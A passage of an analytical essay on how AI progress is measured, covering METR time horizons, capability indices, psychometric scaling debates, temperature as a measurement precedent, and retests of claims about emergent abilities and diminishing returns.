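Noise accounts for some of this. At the low end of Cotra's interval, 318 minutes, the gain would be only 25 minutes. On the 80 percent horizon, the step was about 40 percent as large as all earlier gains combined. But better measurements wouldn't remove the problem, because any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than in its whole earlier history. At the current pace, the horizon doubles about three times a year. In log hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, which is fast but unremarkable.

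The time people need for a task may also grow exponentially with its difficulty. Someone who speaks a little French may take a few seconds longer than a fluent speaker to read a menu, but weeks longer to translate a legal contract. Researchers who study response times on tests often assume that the logarithm of the time depends on the difficulty of the question minus the ability of the person. If they are right, the length of the tasks a person can finish in a day grows exponentially even when the person's ability rises at a steady rate.

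Buyers pay for labour by the hour, so hours are a ratio scale for what a customer saves when AI completes one task. At $100 an hour, a 12-hour task costs $1,200 and a 5-hour task costs $500. But the value of a longer horizon depends on how much work there is at each task length. Suppose a company spends a third of its hours on tasks of up to one hour, a third on tasks of one to ten hours, and a third on tasks of ten to a hundred hours. Each tenfold rise in the horizon then lets AI do the same amount of additional work, so value rises with the logarithm of the horizon even though the company pays by the hour.

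A horizon is also an uncertain guide to actual savings. METR's human times reflect how long tasks would take a new hire or freelance contractor who doesn't know the project. An experienced employee already knows it, and much of their work involves other people or has no automatic test of success. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day's work in any job.

### Unequal doublings

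METR's log scale assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using METR's public results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They started from METR's logistic curve with the same *β* for every AI model, which predicts new results better than separate slopes do. They then replaced log time with a function of log time, *f*, and let the data determine its shape:

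ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* · *f*(log₂ *t*)

The function is a monotone spline, a smooth, never-decreasing curve made of several pieces. All the AI models share this curve, but each has its own ability *α*.

Their second statistical model, of the Rasch type, gives each task a hidden difficulty. Human time predicts this difficulty through *f*, but a task can be harder or easier than its length suggests, and related tasks can deviate from the prediction together. The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs of one task to end the same way. If the runs were independent, about 60 percent of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83 percent were. Ten runs of the same task therefore provide much less information than runs of ten different tasks.

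The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. For example, if the flat stretch were a quarter as steep as the rest of the curve, an improvement that doubled a one-hour horizon would multiply a two-minute horizon by 16.

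To test the new curves, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from curves fitted to the other four. Both of their models beat the straight line on average on all 12 scoring measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95 percent intervals. The old and new curves almost coincide for the strongest AI models, so the flat stretch matters more for the history of the GPT-4 generation than for current horizons.

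Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the fitted abilities without converting them to minutes. After they chose a unit and a zero to match METR's log chart, the abilities were almost identical to METR's original points (*R*² = 0.996). Their corrected horizons were visibly further from those points. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length.

This can happen because an AI model's fitted ability depends on its results across all the tasks, and the flat stretch covers only some of them. A straight line is accurate enough overall to estimate the ability, but it converts that ability into the wrong number of minutes when the answer falls between 2 and 30. Someone who wants to measure the speed of progress could plot the abilities themselves, but their spacing still depends on the logistic curve, as it does on any scale from item response theory.

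The curve could also have flat or steep stretches beyond 30 hours, where Nguyen and Fithian had no data. If one-week and one-month tasks were equally hard for AI, a small improvement would look like a jump from weeks to months. In other fields, human time may predict difficulty poorly. METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success in video understanding, and *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* found the same across a broad range of labour-market tasks.

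Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the way METR handles these times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

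Multiplying every human time by the same factor moves the line up or down on a log chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the rest, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

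### Converting an index into hours

Analysts can also estimate a horizon for a model that METR has never tested. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared its capability scale *C* with METR's horizons and fitted

*h* = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

with *h* in minutes. This explains 85 percent of the variation in log horizons. GPT-4, at 1.60 on the capability scale, gets a horizon of 3.8 minutes, close to METR's 4. GPT-5, at 2.65, gets 181 minutes, compared with METR's 137.

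The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on this scale, and ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55) is 0.34 years, so the horizon should double about every 4 months. The 95 percent interval for the yearly rise gives a range of 3.4 to 5.0 months. A straight line on a capability index and an exponential curve in hours can therefore describe the same progress, and any impression that one chart is more optimistic than the other comes from the choice of vertical axis.

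Converting capability scores to time horizons involves exponentiation, which magnifies small errors. If GPT-5's capability were 2.75 instead of 2.65, its predicted score on WinoGrande, the benchmark that sets the scale's zero and unit, would rise only from 93.4 to 94.0 percent, but its converted horizon would rise from 181 to 262 minutes. An error of 0.3 units would triple the horizon. For the ECI, a rise of 14 points a year and a horizon doubling every 3.6 months imply that about 4 points correspond to one doubling. A model whose ECI is 4 points too high will therefore appear to handle tasks about twice as long as it can.

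Small differences in growth rates also compound quickly. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra noted that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and her median forecast was 24 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a five-hour horizon grows to 42 hours in 11 months, roughly the working week that METR's update reported in November.

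### Horizons on real work

Naam compared horizons converted from ECI with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At 80 percent success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier on 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. The original *AI 2027* scenario, an influential forecast of very rapid progress, gave horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's.

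These ratios are large, but they concern the level of the horizon. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about a year and a half at the current pace, and a constant factor wouldn't change the doubling time. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. It has also found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and when people judge their work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. Naam points out that benchmarks favour tasks with clear-cut answers. The comparison is a strong reason not to apply METR's hours directly to everyday research, but it doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

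Naam's evidence about speed is that the gap widened between June and October. METR's trend predicts only slightly more than one doubling in four months, so a modest change in the work that employees give to AI could hide that growth. If employees assign harder tasks as models improve, the success rate at a given length will rise more slowly than it would on a fixed set of tasks.

One of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that the ECI may not be the best measure to convert. But for this alone to explain a factor of 33, the ECI would have to be about 21 points too high, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, which could explain part of the gap at the frontier but not the gap for matching models.

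The third objection, that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, could matter much more. Suppose 15 percent of tasks at every length are impossible. A model then needs to complete 94 percent of the possible tasks to reach 80 percent overall. If its failures on the possible tasks follow the constant-hazard model, its 80 percent horizon is 3.7 times shorter than it would be without the impossible ones. If 19 percent are impossible, it is 18 times shorter, and at 20 percent or more the model has no 80 percent horizon. The 50 percent horizon would shrink by less than a third with either 15 or 19 percent impossible. Comparing 50 percent horizons would therefore help show how much of Naam's gap comes from tasks that no model could have completed.

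### Odds and bits

In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton interprets human time in terms of odds. He treats an attempt as a contest in which the task's strength is its length *t* and the model's strength is its horizon *h*. The chance of success is then

*p* = *h* / (*h* + *t*)

If *β* in METR's logistic curve is fixed at ln 2, or 0.69, a model with a four-hour 50 percent horizon completes one-hour tasks 80 percent of the time and 16-hour tasks 20 percent of the time. The 80 percent horizon is then a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, which matches METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

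On this account, doubling the horizon doubles the odds of success on every task, so the horizon in hours measures those odds on a ratio scale. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months gains about 400 Elo points a year. The jump from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 multiplies the odds on any given task by about 2.5, which sounds much less absurd than the claim that one version brought more progress than the whole previous history of AI. But Nguyen and Fithian's results conflict with the formula for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, where doubling a task's length barely lowers the odds.

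Both human time and odds depend on who takes the test. Hernández-Orallo instead expresses difficulty in bits, a unit from the theory of computation. One way to define it uses a blind search through all possible programs, starting with the shortest. If the solution is *ℓ* bits long and takes *s* steps to run, the search needs roughly 2^*ℓ* · *s* steps, so the difficulty is

*ℓ* + log₂ *s*

A 20-bit solution that runs for 1,024 steps has a difficulty of 30 bits, and each further bit doubles the search. Bits are therefore a logarithmic scale of effort, like log hours, but they don't depend on how quickly a person works. A model that has learned useful methods or already knows the answer can skip most of the search, so a problem with many bits may still be easy for it. The method suits puzzles generated from known rules. Nobody can work out the shortest solution to a week-long software project,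 but researchers can pay a programmer to do the project and record how long it takes.

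## Whether equal gains in score are equal gains in capability

Hours of human work and bits of search are easier to interpret than points on an index, but a clear unit doesn't guarantee that equal steps are equal gains in capability. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, though other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon, while current growth rates imply about 4. Both figures are rough, but if the number of points per doubling has changed, equal steps on both scales can't be equal gains in the same ability.

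Anyone who treats equal gains in score as equal gains in capability relies on four premises:

1. The score puts models in the right order.
2. The ability behind the score comes in amounts, so that one difference can be exactly as large as another.
3. The chosen scale spaces models according to those amounts.
4. That ability is the capability people care about.

Ranking two models correctly on an ability that matters is enough to show that one is better than the other, but showing that progress has sped up requires all four premises to hold.

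### The right order

Benchmark scores can rank models in the wrong order. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. It also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise harder for benchmarks, which would make those models look closer to proprietary ones than they are. These errors matter when comparing models with similar scores, but they are small next to several years of progress at the frontier.

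A test can rank people perfectly without measuring how far apart they are in ability. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, imagine a flawless test of three skills that children learn in a fixed order. Counting the skills each child has mastered ranks the children correctly. But if the skills are reciting the alphabet, recognising letters and reading, the last step seems much bigger than the others. If they are literacy in English, literacy in Latin and fluent conversation in Latin, most of the value lies in the first.

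### Does ability come in amounts?

Perhaps gains in capability have no definite size. The psychologist Joel Michell argues that nobody has shown that mental abilities come in amounts, though he doesn't claim to know that they don't. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), he looked at six textbooks on item response theory. They discussed several reasons why a model might not fit the data, but never the possibility that the trait is merely ordered.

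He thinks a good fit doesn't settle the question. In an earlier experiment, he wrote attitude statements with a built-in order but no set distances between them, and people's responses fitted a strict item response model almost perfectly. Models that allow for random error are easier to satisfy, so he expects them to fit such data too.

He also explains where the distances on these scales come from. Suppose performance on each attempt is ability plus a random error, and the answer is right whenever performance reaches the question's difficulty. Without the error, a right answer would show only that ability was at least as high as difficulty. All the information about distances therefore comes from the assumed shape of the errors, and a test with no random error would, oddly, yield only a ranking. Three models that answer a question correctly 50, 84 and 97.7 percent of the time are equally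 spaced if the errors follow a bell curve. If the errors follow the logistic curve, the second step is about a quarter larger than the first.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, concede that item response models don't directly test whether the trait being measured is quantitative. But they argue that researchers test this assumption together with others, such as the shape of the curve, and regularly reject models that don't fit. No science tests a hypothesis on its own. Michell answers that a researcher who trusts the other assumptions can still attribute a poor fit to this one, and that psychologists never do.

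Michell's argument is the stronger one in this exchange when applied to AI indices. A joint test is useful only if wrong assumptions would produce a visibly worse fit, and a logistic curve and a straight line fitted the data behind the ECI's predecessor about equally well. Data that fit both shapes are unlikely to show whether capability is a quantity at all.

### Conjoint measurement

Weight is easy to establish as a quantity because weights can be combined. Two lumps of clay pressed together weigh as much as the two lumps separately, but abilities can't be combined this way. In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that a quantity can be established without combining. Their theory of additive conjoint measurement starts with the order of an outcome that depends on two things. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, give the physical example of momentum, which depends on mass and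 velocity. An object with twice the mass and half the velocity has the same momentum, so steps in one can measure steps in the other.

For AI, the outcome could be the success rate, which depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty.

| | Easy question | Medium question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Middle model | 82% | 62% | 38% |
| Strong model | 95% | 88% | 73% |

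The middle model does better on the hard question than the weak model does on the medium one (38 percent against 27), so the gain in ability from weak to middle outweighs the added difficulty from medium to hard. The strong model does better on the medium question than the middle model does on the easy one (88 percent against 82), so the gain from middle to strong outweighs the added difficulty from easy to medium. If abilities and difficulties are amounts that add up, the gain from weak to strong must then outweigh the added difficulty from easy to hard. The strong model should therefore do better on the hard question than the weak model does on the easy one, and it does (73 percent against 50).

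Measurement theorists call this condition double cancellation. If the strong model had scored only 45 percent on the hard question, the models and questions would still be in the same order. But no set of abilities and difficulties could reproduce the table, whatever increasing curve turned the difference between ability and difficulty into a success rate. Researchers can therefore test whether ability behaves like an amount.

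Perline, Wright and Wainer caution in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* that some tables satisfy double cancellation and still have no additive scale. Larger tables have to meet further conditions before they can be used to put ability and difficulty on interval scales.

Perline and colleagues argue that the Rasch model, in which log-odds equal ability minus difficulty, puts this theory into practice. They tried it on nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released prisoners, such as whether they had recently held a job. They compared the Rasch estimates with those of a program that, without using a logistic curve, searched for the increasing transformation that made the table most nearly additive. The two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.997, so both methods gave almost the same spacing. But the difficulty of six of the nine items varied with ability, which the Rasch model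 doesn't allow.

Critics object that fitting a probabilistic model doesn't test the theory. Conjoint measurement starts from an observed order, while the Rasch model starts from unobservable probabilities and assumes that they fit an additive pattern. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) accepts that a fitted Rasch model doesn't automatically provide a conjoint scale, but maintains that it could in principle. Borsboom and Mellenbergh add that a real quantity can fail the test. For instance, a question might mislead some of the cleverest people into looking for a more complicated answer, but that wouldn't prove that intelligence isn't a quantity.

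Researchers can run these tests more easily on AI than on people. A pupil remembers a question after one attempt, but a model can start afresh every time, so researchers can measure its success rate on a single question almost directly. Distinguishing a 45 percent success rate from a 50 percent one with reasonable confidence takes about 800 attempts by each model, which is feasible for short questions. Some benchmarks would probably fail the tests. On GPQA, even the order in the table would not hold, because Hu and colleagues found that stronger models did worse than weaker ones on many questions.

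### A test-score gap that changes with the scale

Even if ability is a quantity, the chosen scale may space its amounts wrongly. Many scales fit the same answers equally well, as Lord showed for item response theory. Bond and Lang examined how much the choice of scale affects the well-known finding that the reading gap between Black and white children in American schools is modest when they start school and widens quickly afterwards.

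They measured the gap as the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all scores in that grade. They then looked for transformations that kept the scores in the same order but made the gap grow as little or as much as possible. They also looked for the scale on which early scores best predicted later ones. The table gives the gap in standard deviations on two reading tests.

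| Scale | First test, start of kindergarten | First test, end of third grade | Second test, kindergarten | Second test, third grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Best prediction | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

On the first test, the gap could have grown by anything from 0.05 to 0.64. On the second, it could have grown substantially or almost disappeared. The scales with the least and most growth are deliberately extreme, and on the second test they amount to a few big jumps with almost flat stretches in between. The prediction scale is harder to dismiss, because Bond and Lang chose it for a reason that had nothing to do with the gap. It reduces the growth by a quarter on the first test and turns it into a slight decline on the second. (About 18 percent of third graders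 scored above the highest kindergarten score on the second test, where the researchers had no data to set the scale.)

Bond and Lang (2013) then tried to fix the spacing between scores using an outcome outside the tests. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, they replaced each score with the average number of years of schooling that children with that score eventually completed. On this scale, the black-white gap on a word-reading test tripled, from 0.20 years in kindergarten to 0.60 in third grade.

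Most of that growth came from noise in the early tests. A young child's score on a single day is a poor guide to the future, so children with high and low scores go on to fairly similar amounts of schooling, which makes gaps on the kindergarten scale look smaller. After a correction for measurement error, the commonly reported rapid widening of the gap disappeared. The gap was 0.64 years in kindergarten and 0.68 in seventh grade. In mathematics it went from 1.24 years to 0.89, a decline small enough to be due to chance.

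The people in the sample were too young for their own wages to be informative enough to anchor their scores. Anyone who does anchor scores to wages also has to choose between dollars and the logarithm of dollars. If three scores predict wages of $20, $40 and $80 an hour, the two steps are equal in logarithms, but the second is twice as large in dollars. Bond and Lang regard that choice as essentially a judgement about welfare, which cannot be settled with test data.

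Their scale also can't show whether children as a whole are learning. The average score in every grade equals the average schooling that the children eventually complete, so it stays the same however much they learn from one grade to the next. The scale can still be used to compare two groups, but AI researchers want to measure overall growth. A released model also has no later schooling or career for its scores to predict.

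### From answering questions to capability

A more sweeping criticism is that no available vertical axis measures capability, and that better statistics wouldn't change this. Even a perfect interval scale of success at mathematics questions would only measure success at answering questions, and mathematical skill could rise faster or slower than that. Similarly, an instrument can measure the tremor in a surgeon's hands on a true ratio scale, and steadier hands are better, but halving the tremor doesn't make someone twice as good a surgeon. Below some level, reducing it further makes no difference.

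The value of a gain in score can also depend on the user, so no single scale can make equal gains equally valuable to every user. A mathematician who has a computer check every proof would benefit a lot from a model whose success rate rose from 1 to 10 percent, because failed attempts do little harm. A hospital that wants a model to set drug doses would gain nothing from that improvement, since it would use neither version. But it might care a great deal about an improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent, which the mathematician would barely notice.

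Since Epoch AI's claim is about how "impressive" gains are, one way to test it is to ask experts whether the step between one pair of models is larger than the step between another. Many people were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than its size on the index would suggest. But such reactions also depend on expectations, so they are at most weak evidence against equal spacing.

People can often rank differences in capability even if they can't put numbers on them, which is a reason to doubt that capability is purely ordinal. Almost everyone would agree, for example, that the difference in mathematical skill between a ten-year-old and a professor is larger than the difference between two professors. Such judgements are enough to rule out some scales. They are why critics find it absurd to measure capability in hours of time horizon, since one new version of Claude Opus would then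 outweigh all earlier progress. They are much less useful when the steps are similar in size, as they usually are when people argue about whether progress has sped up.

### Choosing a scale for a purpose

A more practical approach is to give up on capability in general and choose a unit that suits the question.

| Question | Unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How often will the model fail? | Errors or odds | Counts cheap and costly failures alike |
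| How long a task can someone hand over? | Hours of human work | Depends on the worker and the kind of task |
| How much is the model worth? | Money | Prices also reflect competition, and a dollar matters more to some people than others |
| How hard are the puzzles it can solve? | Bits of search | Depends on the reference model and covers only certain puzzles |

Bits come closest to a scale built on theory. Hernández-Orallo considers them a ratio scale that can properly quantify the pace of AI progress. He uses a small language model as a reference to account for what people already know. A solution takes few bits if that model assigns its description a high probability, so a different reference model would give different difficulties. In his test of twelve AI models, ability in bits correlated at 0.76 with the ECI. This is good evidence that the two scales order models similarly, but not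 that either has equal steps.

Money is the most direct measure of economic effects, but it is a poor measure of the technology itself. Revenue can grow because more companies have learned to use an existing model, and it can lag behind capability while they are still learning. The trend over the same period can also differ between two anchors. If the time horizon doubles every year but the extra tasks are worth less and less, progress accelerates when measured in hours but may slow when measured in dollars. These results are compatible as long as whoever reports the trend names the unit.

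### How temperature got its scale

Temperature is the most encouraging precedent. Early instruments showed only whether one thing was warmer than another. Scientists then agreed on fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, and divided the distance between their marks on the tube into equal degrees. But mercury and alcohol don't expand in the same proportions, so two thermometers that agreed at both fixed points could differ by several degrees in the middle, and scientists couldn't tell from the liquids alone which one was right.

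Scientists gradually settled whether equal steps on a thermometer are equal steps in temperature, using several kinds of evidence. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André Deluc mixed hot and cold water in known amounts and found that mercury thermometers came closest to the expected result, although his test assumed that water takes the same heat to warm by one degree at every temperature. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found that gas thermometers agreed with each other better than mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without relying on any particular substance. If an ideal engine takes in 400 joules of heat at one temperature and gives out 300 at another, the ratio of those temperatures is 4 to 3.

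AI measurement so far has little of the evidence that supported temperature scales. The ECI has two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but they only set its zero and unit. Nobody can mix two models in equal parts to find the midpoint between them, as one can with hot and cold water. Thermometers filled with different liquids gave roughly similar readings, whereas percentages, odds and hours can give AI trends entirely different shapes. The relationship between computing power and loss is the closest thing to a law, but the link between loss and other abilities is irregular.

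Unlike psychologists and early physicists, AI researchers can copy, reset and retest the thing they are measuring as often as they like. That could help them find regularities nobody has noticed yet. But not every useful concept ends up with a scale like temperature's. Engineers have measured the hardness of metals for more than a century, by pressing different shapes into them under different loads, and they still use several scales. The tables for converting between these scales are approximate and apply only to particular materials, so engineers choose a test to suit the metal and the job, and report which one they used.

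## Earlier verdicts retested on another scale

AI has no equivalent of the temperature scale, but anyone can retest a claim about progress on a second scale to see whether it holds. Authors and critics have done this for several well-known claims, and found that some reversed completely while others hardly changed.

### Image recognition in 2017

In *Performance Trends in AI*, Sarah Constantin (2017) compared progress in games, speech, language and vision, and concluded that image recognition was slowing down. She plotted accuracy on ImageNet, a yearly contest in labelling photographs. Accuracy rose sharply in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won, and then levelled off.

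After someone pointed out that accuracy has to level off as it nears 100 percent, Constantin switched to the logarithmic error scale. On that scale, ImageNet results from 2010 to 2016 rose roughly in a straight line, apart from a jump in 2012. In a later post, Constantin plotted six more image datasets the same way. Results trended upward on all of them except perhaps MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. She now thought extra computing power had brought roughly constant returns, at least for the past few years.

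The correction shows that she had no good reason to infer a slowdown from the percentages. It is weaker evidence that progress was steady, since she judged the lines by eye and chose the logarithmic scale partly because treating steady exponential decay of errors as linear progress "seems more natural".

Progress on MNIST slowed even when measured in halvings of the error rate. Constantin lists error rates of 0.7 to 0.8 percent in 1998, 0.4 within five years, 0.39 within ten, 0.23 within fifteen and 0.21 within twenty. That is about 0.9 halvings in the first five years and another 0.9 in the next fifteen. The test set has 10,000 digits, so 0.21 percent is 21 mistakes, and a few wrong labels could matter. But even if ten labels were wrong, the corrected figures would be 1.1 halvings in the first period and 1.4 in the second, so the yearly rate in the second period would still be less than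 half that in the first.

AlexNet's jump also appears on every scale tested. It mislabelled 16.4 percent of the images in the ImageNet contest, while every other team up to 2012 mislabelled at least 25 percent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that the jump equalled three years of earlier progress in the raw error rate, four in its logarithm and six in its reciprocal. All three figures are below the ten years that AI Impacts was looking for. However, the earlier trend is very uncertain because the contest was only two years old.

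### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Arithmetic was a prominent example, because GPT-3 models below a certain size seemed unable to do some sums that larger ones could do.

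These results mostly came from all-or-nothing marking, in which an answer counts only if all of it is right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such marking can create a jump where the model improves smoothly. Language models write in tokens, which are short chunks of text. As in a chain of independent steps, a model that gets each token right with probability *p* gets a five-token answer right with probability *p*⁵. Here the running example gives the chance of getting a single token right:

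| Year | Each token right | All five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1% | 3 |
| 2 | 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 3 | 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 4 | 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

With all-or-nothing marking, the model seems almost incapable in year 1 and seems to improve sharply in year 3, even though the number of wrong tokens falls by one each year.

Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the researchers required an exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. They then scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or changes needed to correct them, and performance improved smoothly. Small test sets had also hidden the weaker models' successes, because a model with 1 percent accuracy has a 37 percent chance of getting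 nothing right on 100 questions. With more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which other researchers had listed emergent abilities. Two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92 percent of the list, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers used those metrics overall. A more direct test used Google's LaMDA models. Their jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options. The researchers also created a jump through their choice of metric. When they trained small networks to reconstruct images, the error fell smoothly with network size, but the number of images below a chosen error cutoff rose suddenly.

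"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" concludes only that some claimed jumps in ability are artefacts of measurement, and explicitly leaves room for real ones. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford HAI, saying that the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric. The experiments don't support a claim that broad. Partial credit also isn't always more useful than all-or-nothing marking, since an accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit.

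Several replies found jumps or thresholds that gradual metrics don't remove. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and French–English translation among the tasks where discontinuities remain. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and plotted their scores against training loss. On MMLU and three other benchmarks, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exams, the threshold remained when the researchers used the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score.

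This supports half of the original claim. A long stretch at chance level is a pause on every scale, and extrapolating from it would miss the later rise. But the scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the ability had a clear starting point but did not appear all at once. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests how the mix of questions could produce such a pause. As models grow, results on hard questions first get worse and then improve, while results on easy questions improve, dip, and then improve again. If these opposite changes cancel out, the average stays flat even though the models are changing.

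Luck in training can also produce jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition from hundreds of random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. Models of the same size often fell into two groups, one that could add longer numbers than it had seen in training and one that couldn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump, at a size that depended on the seed. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error, so the choice of metric had not created them.

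Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed 50 small models during training. The probability of the correct next token stayed near zero and then rose sharply between two saved versions of a model. Part of the jump could come from the scale, since a probability follows an S-curve when its log-odds rise steadily. They then copied the attention patterns, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, from the version after the jump into the version before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, which is good evidence of a change inside the model. However, the tasks were very simple, and the largest model had only 410 million parameters.

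*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that several continuous measures shifted at the same time in a small model. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) says that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers still don't know which jumps reflect new internal mechanisms. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes fitting a gradual measure to models below the threshold, using the fit to predict the size at which the all-or-nothing score should rise sharply, and comparing that prediction with the actual jump. A break in the gradual measure itself would be evidence of a real discontinuity.

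### Diminishing returns in 2024

In April 2024, Ethan Mollick wrote that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2024) pointed out that the study behind this figure had measured how quickly the computing power needed for a given performance was falling, rather than capabilities. His own evidence was a chart of MMLU percentages, which showed large gains from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only a small one from GPT-4 to the version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released 13 months later.

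A reader suggested using odds instead, and converted scores of 54, 85 and 87 percent from the chart into odds of 1.17, 5.7 and 6.7. The gains in log-odds are 1.57 and then 0.17, so progress still slows on this scale.

Some of the difference comes from the time between releases. GPT-3 came out almost three years before GPT-4, so the first gain had much longer to build up. The table divides each gain by the time it took.

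| Scale | GPT-3 to GPT-4, per year | GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, per year | Second rate divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 11 | 1.8 | 0.17 |
| Halvings of the error rate | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Log-odds | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Odds | 1.6 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

Progress slowed on all four scales, even in odds, where the invented series accelerated strongly. GPT-4 Turbo would have needed to score about 91 percent to maintain the earlier pace of progress in log-odds.

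The ceiling doesn't explain the slowdown either. Marcus thought the practical limit on MMLU might be 95 percent. With that ceiling and a 25 percent chance level, the second yearly rate in log-odds is still 0.31 times the first. The ceiling would have to be just under 88 percent to make the two rates equal, but the estimate that 6.5 percent of MMLU questions contain errors implies a ceiling of at least 93.5 percent.

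The choice of models is a better objection. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were successive generations, while GPT-4 Turbo was an update within one. The chart also shows only OpenAI's models rather than the whole frontier, although Marcus noted that several other companies had caught up with GPT-4 and none was clearly ahead. As a second check, he used Connections, a word puzzle in *The New York Times* on which models were still far below good human players. He saw a big leap from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 and a modest one from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. Scores on this test weren't close to the ceiling, but OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 within two weeks of each other. The big leap therefore measures the difference between a cheap model and an expensive one, and can't be used as an earlier rate of progress.

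Marcus had good evidence that OpenAI's MMLU scores rose more slowly for 13 months. His conclusion that language models might be approaching a plateau was a forecast, which no choice of scale could establish. In *CONFIRMED* (November 2024), Marcus declared that he had been right, citing a report of slowing improvements in OpenAI's next model. By then the first reasoning models were out, and composite indices start to rise faster that year.

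### A price index for AI

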